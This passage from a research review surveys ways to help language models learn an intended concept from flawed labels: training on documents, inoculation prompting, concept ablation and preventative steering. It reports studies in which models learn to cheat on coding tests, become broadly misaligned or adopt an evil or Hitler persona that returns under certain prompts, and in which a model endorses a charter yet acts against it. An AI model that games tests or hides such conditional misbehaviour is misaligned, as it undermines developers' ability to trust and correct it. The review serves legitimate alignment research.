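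Training on documents had a large initial advantage, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 ordinary examples, and the difference after 5,000 was not statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents was more robust to later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The model trained on documents lost almost 29 points in the first round of later training, while the other lost none. The second model later gained ten points from examples that had nothing to do with animals, which suggests that the test partly measures general skill at answering questions.

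Even the initial advantage may not come from the format. The model trained on documents had 5.12 million tokens about compassion, and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs had 0.19 million, because the documents were longer and training on the pairs counted only the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe this as a comparison between whole training pipelines, not between document and question formats alone. In a separate experiment, they used the same procedure to compare documents about animals with documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the one trained on the urban documents scored 44.8%, so the subject made a difference of about 11 points.

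Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats using more closely matched content. They turned each document about the constitution into a chat by adding a question and lightly rephrasing the document as the answer. Training on the original documents led to better recall of the constitution and fewer invented details than training on the chats. On open-ended questions about Claude's values, the documents were only slightly better. The format may therefore matter more for teaching facts about a concept than for making a model act on it.

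### When the later training contains mistakes

Tice and colleagues, like Brazilek and Tidmarsh, followed their documents with ordinary training data rather than weak labels. Neither group tested what happens when the later data contains mistakes about the intended behaviour. Their results show that earlier text can shape later behaviour, but not that it can correct label errors.

Baines and colleagues came closer to testing this. They replaced 164 of their 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the rules disagree and the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew. If the charter is the intended concept, these are label errors that follow a competing feature, and the other 98% of the labels are correct. A GLM-4.5-Air model first trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time without these errors and 13% of the time with them. In the reverse experiment, 164 charter examples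 lowered the rate of profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. Training on more documents generally gave little extra protection.

Most weak supervisors make far more errors than that, but they also get some of the difficult cases right. The supervisor in the film review example might recognise the most obvious sarcasm. In a similar experiment, the dispatcher followed the charter against profit in 10% of the examples and profit against the charter in another 10%, and the two rules agreed in the rest. Both rules now fitted the examples equally well, but the documents still lost most of their effect.

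In conversation, the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after training with the 164 errors as after training without them. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Ease of prompting, one candidate measure of salience, would have misrepresented what these models had learned to do.

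Faulty rewards can also make training go wrong. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave more widely. To prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, but after the coding training it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

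Documents did carry over as intended when they linked cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. They used only one model and one set of coding problems. If the pattern holds more widely, documents may do little against a competing feature that pretraining has already made prominent, such as what a person would answer.

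An alternative is to train on documents that describe how the model should treat flawed data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a special mode in which an AI may behave badly, and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt that put it in that mode. When tested without the invented word, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

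The results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Writing the documents also required knowing what was wrong with the data. O'Brien and colleagues used that knowledge to get an even lower rate of harmful advice without the documents, by describing the bad behaviour in the prompt during fine-tuning.

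## The case for framing the task in the prompt

Training on documents about a concept can take weeks of work and millions of tokens. A developer who can describe the concept might put the description in the prompt instead, perhaps with a few examples. For the film reviews, the developer could ask whether the writer liked the film and mention that some praise is sarcastic. The model's weights stay the same, so the prompt mostly has to raise the salience of a concept the model already represents.

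Framing the task in the prompt works fairly well in place of fine-tuning, at least for large models. Using such a prompt during fine-tuning on weak labels is riskier, because a model may learn less of a behavior if its training prompt already includes an instruction to do it.

### Prompts in place of fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on seven language tasks: a plain prompt, one with five correctly labelled examples, and one with five examples labelled by a weak supervisor. Models did worse with the weak labels than with the correct ones, so the supervisor's mistakes affected them. Prompting with weak labels was worse than naive fine-tuning on them for small students, but about as good or better for the largest students.

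This result is surprisingly good for so few labels. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, all five labels will be correct in only about one prompt in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%). But five labels are too few to show much of a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. A large model may mainly use the examples to identify the task, while fine-tuning on thousands of labels also teaches it where the supervisor goes wrong.

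Fine-tuning generally did better than prompting when Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, which rewards the student for being confident in its predictions even when they disagree with the weak labels. Overlap between the tasks and the pretraining text may also inflate the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning.

### Examples that fit two features

A few examples often fail to specify a task even when their labels are correct. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-3 responds to such examples. In one prompt, every example labeled "1" was a positive film review and every example labeled "0" was a negative restaurant review, so the label could refer to either the sentiment or the subject.

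Each prompt had 16 examples. Si and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on cases where the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers followed each feature. With no bias toward either feature, the answers would follow each one half the time. They followed sentiment far more often than the subject of a review, its length or its punctuation. This kind of test indicates which of two features is more salient and requires no training.

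They tried four ways to move the model towards a chosen feature:

- **Label words:** replace "1" and "0" with meaningful words, such as "long" and "short".
- **Instruction:** describe the feature at the start of the prompt.
- **Explanations:** add a sentence to each example that gives the reason for its label.
- **Clearer examples:** replace half of the examples with ones that fit only the chosen feature.

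The table shows how often the model followed the chosen feature when this was not the dataset's usual task, averaged over all the datasets:

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Clearer examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

For the instruction-trained model, all three kinds of description worked slightly better than clearer examples. This is encouraging for weak labels, because someone who can't supply more reliable labels may still be able to say what the labels mean. Instructions didn't help the original model, but label words and explanations did.

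The averages combine very different results for different features. On a sentence-pair task, label words for genre (government or fiction) raised the instruction-trained model's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, but label words for sentence length lowered its use of length from 27.3% to 22.8%. The changes worked least well when the model already strongly preferred another feature.

These models are old, and Si and colleagues gave them an easier problem than learning from weak labels. Both features fitted the ambiguous examples perfectly, so a small influence could determine which one the models used. When a supervisor makes systematic mistakes, the competing feature fits the labels better than the intended concept does.

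### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

A developer can also add a prompt to every example during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The obvious choice would be a prompt that describes the intended concept. In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published papers that do the reverse, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Their method asks for the unwanted trait:

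1. Start with training data whose answers show both a wanted trait and an unwanted one.
2. Add a request for the unwanted trait to each prompt, and leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
4. Use the model without the request.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits, but when the training prompts asked for one of them, it mostly learned only the other. After training with the instruction to respond in Spanish, 75% of its answers to other questions were in capitalised English. After training with the instruction to use capitals, 96% were in ordinary Spanish.

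The first of these results depended on the test prompt. The 75% came from a prompt that also told the model to be concise. With only the standard line about being a helpful assistant, the rate was 35%.

#### Faulty training data

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. The closest to the film example is a set of restaurant reviews, which a Llama model learned to score from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less, so ambiance was a competing feature. The test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

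Adding a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts made the model much more accurate on the test. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed one visible test by returning the expected value, without solving the problem. The training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model then solved more problems correctly than it had before training. They suggest that the model learned from these programs to follow instructions and write valid code, without making a habit of cheating.

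The method also reduced toxicity in replies to Reddit posts and agreement with users' wrong answers in maths. But the wording mattered a great deal. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the harmful answers. The models still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described the broad trait rather than the narrow one.

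### How a prompt can account for a trait

Both papers offer a similar explanation. Training changes a model to the extent that its current answers differ from the training answers. If a prompt already makes the model respond in Spanish, the model gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training on them does little to make it respond in Spanish without the prompt.

Wichers and colleagues express this as a rough formula:

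change in the trait without the prompt = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt produces before training)

Here k is the share of what the model learns with the prompt that carries over when the prompt is removed. The formula assumes that training brings the trait to the level in the data.

Suppose a model agrees with users' wrong answers 10% of the time, and the training data would raise this to 90%. If a training prompt already makes the untrained model agree 70% of the time, and k is 0.9, training adds only 0.9 × (90 − 70) = 18 points to the model's behaviour without the prompt. After training, the model agrees 28% of the time without the prompt, instead of 90%.

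The formula predicts that prompts that produce more of the unwanted trait before training should suppress it better afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found this in most of their tests, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. In practice, however, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often fail to produce it before training, possibly because the model refuses.

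Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by creating a new association. They trained a model to speak German when its prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When they used a standard prompt in this second stage, the model started to speak German as Bob too, but when they used "You are Alice", it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice" did not have this effect on a model that had skipped the first stage, so the effect depended on the association learned there. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with capital letters.

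One exception is that none of the prompts made the small Qwen model cheat on the coding problems before training, yet some of them worked very well. According to the formula, a prompt that produces none of the trait can help only if k is low, meaning that little of what the model learns with the prompt carries over. But a low k could also hold back the traits the developer wants.

### When the wanted trait disappears too

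If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may learn to show everything it has learned only when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization, and they argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that it happens often.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on answers that were both French and in capitals, or both poetic and sceptical. A single fixed request for the unwanted trait in the prompt suppressed the wanted trait almost entirely as well. Even irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits. Replacing the fixed request with thousands of rewordings brought the wanted trait back, presumably because the model could no longer rely on one phrase.

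In most of Riché and Warncke's other experiments, rewording the request brought back the unwanted trait too. The effect of irrelevant sentences varied, and in the experiment with Spanish and capitals they strengthened both traits. Each condition had one training run and the models were fairly weak, so individual results may be noise. Still, some of the apparent success of inoculation could come simply from the training and test prompts being different.

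*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the model is trained to predict the prompt as well as the answer.

A partial solution is to show the model some clean examples without the request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which 95% of the answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They paired the clean examples with a variety of ordinary prompts and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training data. All the other examples kept the request for the unwanted trait.

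Across six combinations of models and traits, this preserved more of the wanted trait on average than ordinary inoculation did, and reduced the unwanted trait further. Repeating the clean examples with the request still attached helped less, so repetition alone does not explain the gains.

To use this method with weak labels, someone would have to identify a small set of examples whose labels are almost certainly correct. It is safer to leave doubtful examples out of this set. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed answers among the clean examples, the unwanted trait increased substantially, but putting clean answers among the flawed ones did little harm.

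### When the unwanted trait comes back

Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted trait from the model. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and found that they still misbehaved when told "You are evil". Oddly, "You write secure code" also caused some of the misbehaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler. It contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary ones. Models trained on it without an inoculation prompt said "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time without the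 prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with it.

Other prompts also triggered the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, since the persona then returned only with prompts very similar to that one.

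The effect is weaker when the model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they repeated that prompt at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Weak labels come from another model or a person, so the 21.6% figure is probably more relevant.

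A prompt's similarity to the training prompt seems to matter more than its meaning in bringing back a suppressed trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts which restore more of the suppressed behaviour also produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an invented word for a mode in which an AI may behave badly. They found that the model often still behaved badly when they negated the training prompt or replaced the word with English synonyms.

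*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes replacing the typed request with a learned label that ordinary text can't easily imitate. After training on data that rewarded cheating, no typed prompt brought back much of the trait. The method failed on the maths task, where the models still agreed with wrong answers, and on the Reddit task, where they still harassed people.

### Naming the intended concept

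The explanation for inoculation applies to traits that developers want as well as traits they don't. When a model trains on weak labels, a prompt that names the intended concept might therefore cause it to learn less of that concept for use without the prompt. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained a student on a weak supervisor's labels with a prompt that named the concept.

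Suppose a developer fine-tunes a large model on the film labels with a prompt that explains the task and warns about sarcasm. The model may already label most reviews correctly with that prompt, so the correct labels teach it little. The labels that still differ from its predictions are mostly the supervisor's mistakes on sarcastic reviews. Much of the remaining training would then push the model to copy those mistakes, which the prompt was meant to prevent.

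The Spanish experiment supports the first part of this argument. Tan and colleagues treated Spanish as the unwanted trait, but if a developer had wanted Spanish, asking for it during training would have prevented the model from learning it as a default.

Wichers and colleagues came across the problem by accident. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were empathetic and playful, using prompts that asked for playful replies. They hoped it would learn only empathy, but it learned neither trait, apparently because playful replies also tend to be empathetic, so the prompt already explained both. The method worked almost perfectly when the wanted trait was playfulness and the unwanted one was brevity.

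These are matters of style, and a model may learn to classify reviews in a different way. The problem would also matter less if the developer kept the prompt after training. This is easy for a classifier or a reward model, whose prompts the developer controls, but harder for a chatbot, whose users write their own. Training on documents should avoid the problem, because what the model learns from them is in its weights and does not depend on a prompt.

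The same reasoning suggests describing the supervisor's mistakes in the training prompt instead, for example by asking for the label that a reader who misses sarcasm would give. Most weak labels are correct, so this description would be irrelevant to most examples, but that may not matter much. When Wichers and colleagues trained models on good answers to prompts that asked for bad behaviour, they found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions. The larger difficulty is that someone has to know what the mistakes are. Alex Mallen, a co-author of that paper, notes that fine-tuning on fixed answers needs quite specific prompts for the best results, while Anthropic found that general ones work well in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

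An experiment could test the inference by repeating the usual weak-to-strong procedure with four groups of students. All of them would train on the same weak labels, but with different prompts:

| Training prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A neutral request for a label | Baseline |
| A description of the intended concept | Tests whether naming the concept reduces what the model learns |
| A description of the supervisor's mistakes | Tests whether inoculation works on weak labels |
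| An irrelevant sentence | Measures the effect of any fixed prompt |

Before training, the experimenter would measure how accurately the large model labels reviews with each prompt. After training, the experimenter would test every student twice, once with its training prompt and once with the neutral one. The results should include a separate score for the examples that the supervisor gets wrong. Repeating the experiment with many rewordings of each prompt would show how much the results depend on a particular phrase. Training strong ceiling models with the same prompts would let the experimenter compare PGR.

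If the inference is right, students trained with a description of the concept should do worse on the neutral test than both the baseline students and those trained with an irrelevant sentence. The gap should be largest for the descriptions that worked best before training. If students trained with a description instead beat the baseline on the neutral test, then naming the concept during training has made it more salient even after the prompt is removed.

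## The case for steering with concept directions

Steering acts on a concept direction in the model's activations, so unlike a prompt, it does not depend on wording. A developer can also adjust its strength precisely, because the strength is a number.

Steering might help a student learn from weak labels by strengthening the intended concept or by weakening a competing feature, such as the presence of cheerful words in a film review. The evidence for weakening a feature is much better, because most experiments on steering during training have tried to weaken something unwanted.

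### Finding and using a direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to compare examples that show the concept with examples that show its opposite. Satchel Grant and colleagues did this for an "evil" persona in *Shifting the Gradient*. They prompted a language model to answer questions both with and without the persona, used another model to discard answers that did not fit, and recorded the activations at each layer. The direction is the difference between two averages:

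v = (average activation for evil answers) − (average activation for the opposite answers)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average activation is (5, 6) for reviews whose writers liked the film and (2, 2) for reviews whose writers did not. The direction is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8).

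A new review has the activation h = (4, 2). Its component along the direction is h · u = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. A developer can change this component in two ways:

- Adding the direction gives h + εv, where ε is the strength. With ε = 0.5, the activation becomes (5.5, 4) and the component rises from 4 to 6.5.
- Projecting the direction out gives h − (h · u)u = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), and the component falls to zero.

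Projection also gives the two groups of reviews the same average, (0.32, −0.24), although individual reviews may still differ in other ways that reveal the writer's opinion.

Finding the direction requires sorting the examples into two groups, and weak labels may be good enough for this. If 30% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the averages become (4.1, 4.8) and (2.9, 3.2). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which is shorter than (3, 4) but points the same way. Systematic errors do more harm. For example, if the supervisor mistakes sarcasm for praise, the direction will tilt towards cheerful words.

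Steering also depends on how the concept direction is extracted. Ordinary labels treat a concept as equally active in every example of a group. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) replaces them with graded labels based on the model's attention, which allowed successful steering towards more than 90% of 512 concepts. When steering fails, the cause may therefore be a poorly extracted direction rather than the model lacking the concept.

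### When concepts become steerable

Some concepts are easier to steer than others, and a model may be able to express a concept long before anyone can steer it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested copies of the model CrystalCoder saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy a little chat training, found directions for six emotions, added them to the activations and asked ChatGPT to rate the emotion in its replies.

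Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger before then. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

She and her colleagues think that steering requires the model to both represent a concept and separate it linearly from others. The directions they extracted for anger looked like noise before the halfway point of training. They found a similar pattern on four sets of reading and reasoning questions, where directions based on correct and incorrect answers lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. On two of the sets, accuracy improved only in the final copy of the model.

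These results come from two models with about 7 billion parameters, and ratings of emotion are subjective. But the results suggest that ease of prompting and ease of steering are different properties, so a concept could be salient in one sense and not in the other. Steering is also unlikely to help with a concept that the model represents only in a form entangled with other concepts.

### Removing a competing feature

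Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* describes the method as projecting an unwanted concept out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. The concept can occupy a subspace spanned by several directions. The projection applies in both the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and the backward pass, which determines how to change the weights.

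With a single direction u, the projection replaces each activation h with Ph, where P = I − uuᵀ and I is the identity matrix. Later layers then cannot use the component along u to predict the label. The gradient also passes through P on its way back to earlier layers, so it does not train them to produce more or less of the concept along u.

Suppose a developer projects out the direction for cheerful words while training a student on the film labels. The student can no longer use cheerful words to predict which negative reviews the supervisor marked as positive. It would have to memorise those reviews or find another clue, while the writer's opinion would still predict most of the labels. If Lang and colleagues are right that students improve when their teachers' mistakes are hard to fit, projecting out the direction should help.

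However, CAFT makes the intended concept more salient only relative to its rival. It doesn't make the student represent the writer's opinion any more clearly, and the student may rely on another competing feature that the developer did not remove, such as the length of the review.

Removing the feature for cheerful words can also damage the concept of a favourable opinion, because the two usually go together. If the unit direction for cheerful words is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for favourable opinions is (1, 0), projecting out the cheerful direction turns the opinion direction into (0.64, −0.48). Its length falls from 1 to 0.8, so the signal for the writer's opinion loses a fifth of its strength.

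In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with several other methods on nine combinations of models and traits. In each, the training answers showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one, the answers were in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

On average, CAFT was worse than the best of the earlier methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting, one of those earlier methods, in three cases where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait. The results varied greatly between cases and the averages had wide confidence intervals, so CAFT may still be the better choice for some tasks. None of the nine cases used labels from a weak supervisor.

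An experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests one reason removing a direction may not be enough. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on evil answers, but deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction at every layer. The model still scored 89.6 out of 100 for evil behaviour, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Unlike CAFT, this method left the direction available in the forward pass. But the training signal never pushed the model directly along that direction, so the model must have learned the trait in some other way.

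### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT. A developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, along with the term "persona vectors" for directions that track character traits. The vector supplies the trait during training, much as an inoculation prompt does, so the weights learn less of it.

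Suppose a model's activations have a component of 1 along the direction of an unwanted trait, and the training answers would fit best with a component of 4. What the model learns depends on how much the developer adds:

| Added during training | Change in the model's own component | Component after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 4 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |

In the last row, the vector supplies more of the trait than the answers call for, so training pushes the model away from the trait. Grant and colleagues found the same reversal in the Qwen model. Raising ε slightly moves every activation along v, so the slope of the loss (the measure of how badly the model fits the answers) is the sum of its slopes along v at each position:

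dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

The fit is best where this sum is zero, which happened at a strength of about 0.75. At higher strengths, training shifted the model's own activations in the opposite direction from the vector. After training at a strength of 2, they were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's, compared with 5.7 units higher after ordinary training and 2.2 units higher after inoculation prompting.

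Preventative steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued to train an evil model on evil answers, it ended up 61 points less evil with preventative steering than without it. Inoculation with a small set of prompts made a difference of less than one point.

#### What else the model fails to learn

Stronger steering gives more protection but makes the method less selective. On the most extreme evil answers, Grant and colleagues report that ordinary training gave an evil score of 91.7. Preventative steering lowered this to 33.3 at strength 2 and to 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same length as the evil one barely helped, so the protection depends on the vector's meaning.

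One experiment tested whether steering also blocks harmless learning by training the model on evil answers rewritten in capital letters. A selective method should let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, and the evil score was still 37.5. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. This matters for weak labels because the student has to learn the concept from the same training while ignoring the mistakes in the labels.

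The method also works much better for some traits than for others. At a strength of 2, it only lowered hallucination in the Qwen model from 99.3 to 86.0. In a Llama model, the evil score was 55.8 with this method and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on four sets of subtly harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, that can cause emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues wanted to prevent this while still letting the model learn the narrow task, since a company offering fine-tuning does not want to stop its customers' models from learning. They measured the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions like those in the training data:

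| Training data | General, ordinary training | General, with steering | Narrow, ordinary training | Narrow, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Preventative steering cut general misalignment by about 97% on average, but on three of the four datasets the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. Steering interfered less with learning harmless tasks. The model still learned new meanings for arithmetic symbols, and its accuracy on questions in Faroese was 48.8% with steering, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

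The method failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at a strength of 1, the score stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. In this kind of training the model writes the answers it learns from, so a vector that disrupts its answers also spoils its training data. An inoculation prompt did not cause this harm. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results without steering, by mixing a small share of carefully chosen ordinary answers into the training data.

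#### The November 2026 audit

Steering with a direction for one trait may also affect others. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using two Qwen models and a Llama model. They trained each model on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, while steering at a range of strengths. They measured general knowledge, coherence and the trait itself, and used three tests of how the models respond to harmful requests.

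Knowledge and coherence barely changed. Steering against hallucination made all three models safer on two of the tests. This side effect was much larger than the reduction in hallucination, and hallucination rates stayed at 70% or more. Steering against sycophancy had small effects on safety, though every model became safer on at least one test and less safe on at least one other.

The hallucination data itself seems to have made the models less safe, so the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage. Each result also comes from a single training run. But a developer who steers a student away from a competing feature would still have to check for changes in unrelated behaviour, because good scores for knowledge and coherence would not reveal them.

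#### Replacing the vector with an adapter

An adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model, can capture a trait in more detail than a single vector can. Riché and colleagues propose training one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait and freezing it. The developer then trains a second adapter on the real task while the first is attached, and keeps only the second.

In the nine cases in *Inoculation Adapters*, the basic version of the method suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. A version that learned when to apply the frozen adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. An adapter with random weights did not help. The examples of the unwanted trait did not have to resemble the task data, so a developer could perhaps train the inoculation adapter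 to judge restaurant reviews by their cheerful words, then use it while training a student on film reviews.

### Steering towards the intended concept

A developer who wants a student to learn a concept should probably not add the concept's vector during training and then remove it, for the same reason that naming the concept in a training prompt may backfire. Keeping the vector in place after training would avoid the problem.

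The developer can also subtract the vector during training. In the earlier example, the model's own component was 1 and the best fit was 4. If the developer subtracts 2, training has to raise the model's own component to 6 for the total to reach 4. When the subtraction stops, the component is still 6, which is more of the concept than best fits the labels.

Grant and colleagues tested a more forceful way to make a concept salient. They trained Qwen on ordinary answers but altered the training signal so that it always pushed the activations further along the evil direction. The model's evil score rose from 0.0 to 97.7. They report that the same manipulation along a random direction had no effect. Training along a concept direction can therefore teach a concept that is absent from the data.

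As a side effect, this kind of forcing lowered the model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, and coherence collapsed if the forcing continued beyond one pass through the data. A strong push could also override the labels. For example, if the direction for a favourable opinion is skewed towards cheerful words, a student would learn that error even from correctly labelled reviews.

No one seems to have published a direct test of steering towards the intended concept before or during training on a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues suggest a related procedure, which first uses the weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracts it with a simpler method based on linear probes. After they fine-tuned a large model on weak labels, a linear probe trained on correct labels did noticeably better than the fine-tuned model.

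A developer could also look for a steering direction at that stage. If She and colleagues are right that steering depends on linear separation, the concept should be easier to steer by then. But the probe needed correct labels to perform that well, and a direction based on weak labels might capture the supervisor's mistakes instead of the concept.

### Moving a direction from a weak model to a strong one

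A weak model could supply the direction itself instead of labels. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ConTrans*, moved concept vectors from models with 7 billion parameters into models with 13 billion and about 70 billion:

1. Find the concept's direction in the small model by comparing contrasting examples.
2. Run the same text through both models and record their activations.
3. Find the matrix F that best converts the small model's activations into the large model's, by minimising the squared error ‖h_small F − h_large‖².
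4. Multiply the small model's vector by F and add the result to the large model's activations while it runs.

For honesty, the contrasting examples were questions that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. This step used no correct answers. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from small chat-trained models and tested the large models on multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions:

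| Large model | Without the vector | With the vector | Its own chat-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 17.9% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| Code LLaMA 13B | 17.3% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.0% | 30.8% | 36.7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 22.1% | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Code LLaMA 70B | 19.6% | 33.4% | 23.7% |
| LLaMA 65B | 17.4% | 31.8% | none |

The small LLaMA 2 chat model, which was the source of the vector, scored 31.2%, and both larger LLaMA 2 models did better. This resembles a student outperforming its weak supervisor, although the larger models did not train on anything the small one produced. A vector for fairness also reduced the share of toxic replies from 79–92% to 34–54%.

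The results support the idea that a model can represent a concept without readily using it. Honesty vectors from small models without chat training raised the 13-billion-parameter models' scores to only 25–27%, while vectors from chat-trained models raised them to 31–37%. Dong and colleagues conclude that concepts form during pretraining and that chat training activates them.

The large model probably has to represent the concept already for steering to work. When emotion vectors were moved among five models of different sizes, the two smallest neither supplied useful vectors nor responded to those from other models. In these two, the activations for different emotions did not form distinct groups.

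Later work has moved directions between newer models in much the same way. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes and steering vectors remain effective after the move. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was steered with directions from a smaller Gemma model towards simple behaviours, such as writing in French or mentioning dogs.

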